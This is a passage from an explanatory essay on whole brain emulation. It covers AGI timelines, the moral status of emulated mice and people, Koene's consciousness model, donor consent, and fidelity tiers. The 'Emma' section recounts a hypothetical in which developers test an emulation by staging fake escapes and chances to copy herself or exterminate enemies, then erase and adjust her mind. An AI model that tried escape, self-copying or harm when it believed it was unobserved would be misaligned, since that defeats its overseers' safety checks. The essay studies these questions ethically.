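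The first figure is more than a thousand times McIntyre's. But the dialogue tentatively credits McIntyre as one source of an earlier estimate of about $100 billion, so the $100 million in Foresight's account may refer to a cheaper method or may be a mistake. The workshop itself gave only small grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to three projects chosen by a vote of its participants. A survey of imaging methods won the vote.

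### How the forecasts look in 2026

McIntyre's five years end in May 2028, and even the mouse connectome is still incomplete. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest if AGI does not arrive first, but its author expects AGI well before then. AGI could speed up emulation, but growing neurons, slicing tissue and testing the method on mice would still take at least six months, and probably more than a year.

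The memo also weakens the hope of gaining time. One emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips used for AI, cost about $40,000 an hour and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that speed, it could do at most about twenty years of thinking during Salamon's four-year lead. Chips will get cheaper for both emulation and AI.

Human values might not survive the copying either. Drugs, hormones and loss of sleep alter how synapses change, which affects a person's learning and mood. An emulation that got the rules for these changes slightly wrong might be recognisable as the original and yet, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". According to the memo, developers can also already see more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and will have tested the model far more thoroughly.

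The same memo also weakens the case that emulation research is dangerous, estimating that $100 million spent on WBE would bring AGI forward by about a day. All these figures are rough, and the author worked out many of them with the help of the AI model Claude. But the case for hurrying is weakened more because, unlike the case for caution, it depends on emulation arriving in time.

Emulation might still matter if governments agreed to a worldwide moratorium on AI development that lasted long enough for someone to build an emulation. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that a moratorium would be politically possible. A $100 million investment would bring emulation forward by about nine days. In about 0.3% of such cases, those nine days would let emulation arrive before the moratorium collapsed rather than after. If emulations that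 arrived in time cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the investment would lower the overall risk by about three in a million. The author considers that poor value, but thinks $10 million might be worth spending.

The net-harm essay's author fears the research most in this situation. A large emulation project during a moratorium would let people keep discovering powerful algorithms, which would gradually weaken the moratorium. Anyone who funds WBE for use during a moratorium would need to keep its results from leaking, and the author doubts that a project large enough to succeed could do so.

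Different views of the danger imply different rules for publication. If the essay is right, funders should avoid projects that aim at a human emulation, and scientists should not publish connectomes. If WBE spending advances AI by only a day, secrecy would protect very little and would slow medicine and basic neuroscience. Byrnes's position implies that scientists should publish maps of the brain's drives but be wary of publishing papers that explain how the cortex learns. Thiergart, who still thought emulation might be useful for alignment, wanted its technical insights kept confidential.

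Money is best spent now on work that would be useful even if emulation comes too late to affect AGI. When asked how he would start spending $1 billion, Dalrymple listed better tags for membrane proteins, an X-ray facility for brain imaging and a finished emulation of the worm *C. elegans*. These would help neuroscience whichever technology came first. Byrnes's account also supports mapping the hypothalamus before the cortex, whether or not anyone ever builds an emulation. The case for funding work to make emulations cheap enough to compete with AI is weaker. The memo suggests that this might mean training a smaller network on the behaviour of a full emulation, which could require putting an emulated person through years of experience to produce the data.

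## 2024 to 2026: consent, moral status and rights

An emulated person might object to spending years producing training data. Whether others would have to consider her objection depends on her moral status, meaning whether her interests matter for her own sake. On 30 June 2024 Carboncopies held an online panel on the neuroethics of WBE. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *Livestream Event* (2024), the audience could ask questions after each topic. The title of a recording on a third-party video site, *neuroethics of whole brain emulation*, names Sandberg as the moderator. Carboncopies did not name the panellists in its announcement or list of events, and did not report on the panel in its July–August newsletter (Carboncopies Foundation, 2024). None of these sources mentions Sulzen.

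The Carboncopies Foundation also runs a Neuroethics Discussion Forum, whose topics include the legal status of digital minds, the privacy of mental data and the treatment of research animals, "both biological and digital". The treatment of digital animals is the most immediate of these problems, because researchers will probably emulate mice long before people.

### Virtual mice

Ten years before the panel, Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed a principle of analogy for the treatment of emulated animals, whose moral status is uncertain. Under this principle, people judge how they treat an emulated animal by what would be acceptable if the animal were alive. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015) gives his reasoning from a talk in Oxford. He argued that an experiment too painful for a biological animal may also be too painful for its emulation, and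 since nobody can know, researchers should be cautious.

Computer simulations could spare many laboratory animals. An emulation that responded exactly as a mouse does would be the ideal replacement, but its moral status would also be the hardest to dismiss. It can stand in for a mouse in a study of pain only if it reproduces whatever the mouse's brain does when the mouse is in pain, and that is the best reason to suspect that the emulation suffers.

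In a hypothetical case, a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that its mouse emulation can suffer, and it plans 1,000 runs of a painful experiment. The expected number of suffering mice is 10% of 1,000, or 100. But all the runs use the same emulation, so there is a 90% chance that none of them causes suffering and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. Trial runs wouldn't show whether the emulation can suffer, because it would behave the same way in either case. If the runs replaced an experiment on 50 living mice that would certainly suffer, there is a 90% chance that the switch would spare those mice and cause no other suffering, yet it would double the expected number of sufferers from 50 to 100.

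The analogy is harder to apply to death. A researcher can restore a deleted mouse emulation from a saved copy, and the rules for living mice don't cover whether deleting one of 1,000 identical runs resembles killing. Researchers can use the principle to decide how to handle pain. They might be able to block an emulation's pain signals without the side effects of a drug, and they would have little excuse for not doing so if the experiment doesn't depend on pain.

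Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, point out that scientists already use large brain simulations to study disease, often with no sign that they have considered the ethics. Their example is a supercomputer model of how Parkinson's disease progresses. Such models fall far short of emulations, so the chance that they suffer is presumably small.

### Would an emulated person feel anything?

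Koene has built a model of consciousness around people's reports of what they feel, which a mouse can't give. Carboncopies published a summary of the model in December 2025 under the name Transparent Anthropic Coordinate Transformation, or TACT. The model grew out of a year of readings in the foundation's journal club on consciousness. One of the foundation's worries was that a medical emulation might be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like the patient but has no experience.

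Koene's premise is that nobody has access to pure experience, only to reports of it. Even silent introspection, in his view, consists of the brain recording "I experienced X" in working memory. He concludes that scientists can study experience by studying the mechanisms that produce these reports. On his account, a first-person point of view arises in any system that has a consciously accessible model of the world, a learned model of itself within that world, and relations that locate everything else relative to itself.

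The brain can't observe the processes that produce its map, so the self at the centre of the map seems basic rather than constructed. Koene draws here on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who describes conscious experience as a transparent simulation. The name includes "anthropic" because only systems that can report on themselves ever wonder why experience has a centre. Koene also cites evidence that reports of experience combine information over roughly 300 to 400 milliseconds, which suggests the brain assembles its "now" after the event.

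If TACT is right, experience needs nothing beyond the right functional organisation, and a faithful emulation would not be a zombie. Koene does not claim to explain the character of particular experiences, such as the look of red.

A sceptic can answer that he has explained why people report experience, but not why they have any. By definition, a zombie would have the same models and give the same reports, so the explanation fits the zombie equally well. Even if we can learn about experience only through reports, it doesn't follow that experience is the same thing as those reports, just as a distant star isn't the same thing as the signals astronomers receive from it. The phrase "consciously accessible" is also a problem. If it means that the system experiences its model of the world, TACT assumes part of what it is meant to explain. If it means only that the system can use the model in reasoning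 and speech, the phrase could describe a zombie too.

Koene could reply that if the mechanism fully explains why people insist that they have experiences, any experience separate from the mechanism would play no part in that insistence, and people would be right about their own minds only by luck. This is a good reason to think that experience comes with the mechanism. But it supports the general view that function is enough for experience more than it supports TACT, and it doesn't provide a test for experience in an emulation.

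Koene's conclusion would reassure patients but should worry engineers. None of TACT's components requires a perfect copy, so a botched emulation with a model of the world and of itself would also have a point of view. A project would probably produce many botched emulations before a good one.

Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give a human emulation at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They consider it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that it has interests comparable to a human's below 1%. They argue that even a 1% risk is far higher than the risks people let airlines and drinks companies impose, so anyone who imposes it owes a justification. They concede that it is hard to see how science could conclusively rule out the view that consciousness requires biology.

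### What a donor could agree to

In its December 2025 newsletter, Carboncopies listed informed consent for patients among the concerns of its Ethics Framework. Consent is informed when the patient understands what will happen and what could go wrong. Doctors could explain a brain scan well enough, but they would have much more trouble explaining what it would be like to live as the resulting emulation.

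Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe several risks of emulation. Software that misses synapses while tracing the brain could erase or distort memories. A crude emulation might be prone to mental disorders, possibly including some not found in nature. Outsiders could read its thoughts fairly easily, and a hacker could torture it for ransom. Even after a successful upload, leaving a biological body behind could change someone's personality, needs and goals.

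A donor could check how earlier patients' emulations did on fidelity tests, but her own emulation can't be tested until it exists, and if the scan destroys her brain, it will be too late to change her mind. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. They also assume that WBE works and leave aside the disputes about consciousness and identity, but a donor can't do either. Choi, in *Uploading the Mind*, quoted Sandberg as saying that emulation would offer an escape from mortality "assuming one agreed emulations were a continuation of one's identity". An honest consent form for the first patients would have to say that experts disagree about whether they are. Someone with weeks to live might reasonably sign it anyway, but a healthy thirty-year-old has far more to lose.

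The donor's signature would not settle what anyone may do to the emulation afterwards. If the emulation is a new person, the donor can't sign away its freedom, just as parents can't commit a child to a lifetime of work. If the donor continues as the emulation, as branching identity holds, she keeps the right to withdraw that every research volunteer has. The donor can authorise the scan and perhaps the first run, which has to go ahead without the emulation's consent because nobody can ask it before switching it on. After that, researchers need the emulation's own agreement on either view of identity, so they don't have to wait for a dispute that may never end.

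### Stopping and leaving

Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering upload who asks the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. They expect operators to disagree about what is acceptable, and think regulations might allow some choices and forbid others. An emulation that can think clearly would seem to have the same claim as a patient who refuses further treatment. A faulty emulation is a harder case, because the fault may be causing the request or preventing the emulation from making one.

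Unlike a doctor treating a patient, the operator of an emulation can pause it, save its state and start it again later, with no time lost from the emulation's point of view. Anyone who saw signs of severe distress could pause it at once and leave the decision about deletion to somebody with no financial stake. An endless pause is little better than deletion, so the decision would need a deadline. The donor could name a person to make it, as patients now do in case they lose the capacity to decide for themselves. If she survived the scan, she could make it herself, but she would have a conflict of interest if, as Ulrich suggested, she had to share her property with the emulation.

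A human volunteer can leave a study by walking out of the laboratory, but an emulation would first have to know that it was an emulation, and then have a way to refuse that the operator couldn't edit or ignore. The refusal would also have to cover its backups, or the operator could restart it from a copy saved before it refused.

An emulation that left a project would also need somewhere to go. Linssen and Koene warn that an emulation built for one operator's special hardware might be unable to move to another operator's. For it, leaving the project could mean ceasing to exist. They suggest that the law could make an emulated person the owner of the hardware that runs her, just as people own their bodies. That would help, but she would still depend on others for electricity and repairs. Chomanski, a philosopher who examines the vulnerability of emulations, notes that this vulnerability has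 received less attention than other problems.

### Paying for a better emulation

Operators would also have to decide how accurate an emulation to provide, and greater accuracy costs more money. A simulation advances in small time steps. Halving the step typically doubles the computation, but if the step is too long, neurons fire in false synchrony. Storing each synapse's strength less precisely saves a lot of memory and power because there are so many synapses. Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell different packages, with customers paying more for greater accuracy, faster thought, safer backups or better protection from viruses.

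People on the cheap packages might live with mental impairments that richer people avoid. People on the expensive ones could think faster and earn more, which would widen the gap. Linssen and Koene think competition could help push prices down, but competition works best when customers can switch, and some emulations might be stuck with one operator. They also propose a legal minimum for fidelity. This would stop companies from lowering quality to save money, but it would also raise the cheapest price. A dying person who couldn't afford the minimum might have preferred a flawed emulation to none.

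An emulation should not lose any rights for scoring low on a fidelity test. The tests measure how closely it matches the original, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. A poor match is evidence that the company did its job badly. The emulation could still suffer as much as an accurate one, and it would probably need more protection. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that nobody agrees on which capacity, such as consciousness or self-awareness, gives an upload moral status, and they call finding adequate tests for it a task of "grave importance".

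### Emma

Safety testing creates a further problem, because it may work only if the emulation doesn't know it is being tested. Bradley and Saad explore this through a story set in 2080, in which a non-profit called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts as an incoherent average of them all and needs the equivalent of several million years of processing, some of it in states like dreaming or psychosis, before she can think clearly.

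OpenMind then has to make sure Emma is safe. It tricks her into believing she has escaped, and offers her fake chances to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. It induces fear when she has unwanted thoughts, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her values hold. About ten million years pass for Emma while just under two pass outside. After another ten billion subjective years of tests on many copies, OpenMind puts her on the market, with special editions for militaries and totalitarian regimes.

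Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. OpenMind creates her for its own purposes, destroys unwanted versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her thoughts, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Bradley and Saad argue that developers could easily commit each of these wrongs while making an emulation safe, and would have to avoid or justify every one. They do not predict that a typical emulation would suffer all ten.

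Getting Emma's consent would not solve the problem. She can't agree in advance to the process that makes her capable of agreeing. She also couldn't give informed consent to the safety tests, because they depend on misinforming her. OpenMind could train her to say yes, but Bradley and Saad distrust consent that a company has engineered, especially to harmful treatment that mostly benefits others. They compare such treatment to donating a kidney to a stranger, for which doctors need much stronger evidence of consent than for routine treatment. Because training keeps changing her, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next.

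OpenMind might try to make up for the harm by giving Emma a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer with an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel: supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Likewise, kindness to later Emmas doesn't compensate the ones OpenMind deleted. The company might also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, they will create the race they fear.

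Safety is a better defence, since deceiving an emulation during tests may be the lesser evil if releasing it untested could endanger humanity. When discussing Emma's destruction, Bradley and Saad respond that OpenMind can hardly plead self-defence against a danger it knowingly created. This is a convincing reason not to create Emma, but a much weaker reason to release her untested, which they don't recommend. They conclude that developers should delay such systems until the ethical problems are resolved.

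Emma is also a blend of many people, trained to be a worker, whereas a patient's emulation would start with one person's character and values. Its makers would have less reason to rewrite its mind, and the patient would expect them not to. The makers might still have to discard defective versions and monitor the ones that worked. The emulations that Salamon hoped would do thousands of years of safety research would be in a position closer to Emma's, since people would create them for their labour and would need to be sure of their values.

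### Principles and rules

The Carboncopies Foundation's *Ethics Framework* proposes non-binding principles under four themes: personal identity and continuity, moral status, access and global justice, and safety and oversight. The moral status theme includes the question of whether functional equivalence to a brain is enough to give an emulation moral status. The access theme covers fair access, so that whole brain emulation doesn't benefit only a privileged few, and the safety theme covers safety reviews, transparency and accountability.

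Carboncopies began the work partly because it had seen people address the ethics of AI only after the technology was in use. It calls the framework a "living document" and invites public comment. As a volunteer-run charity, Carboncopies can adopt such principles for its own projects but can't impose them on a company like OpenMind.

Linssen and Koene suggest that future law cover minimum fidelity and hardware ownership. Bradley and Saad's policy proposals are also tentative. They raise the idea of a worldwide moratorium on emulations and deep learning systems more advanced than today's, but admit it may be unrealistic. Their more modest ideas include research funding, legal protection for systems that merit moral consideration, and bans on designs that combine signs of consciousness with dangerous abilities.

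They also suggest a tax based on how strongly a system shows signs of moral status, multiplied by how badly its owner would be treating it if it had that status. A company would pay little tax on a system it puts to work if the system shows almost no such signs, or on a likely mind that it treats well.

Sandberg's principle would be the easiest to turn into a rule. Laboratories already have committees that decide how much pain an experiment may cause a living animal, and those committees could apply the same standard to emulated animals. Committees for human research could examine the scan and the donor's consent. They could not consult the emulation until it was running, so they would have to decide beforehand who could pause it and how it could refuse.
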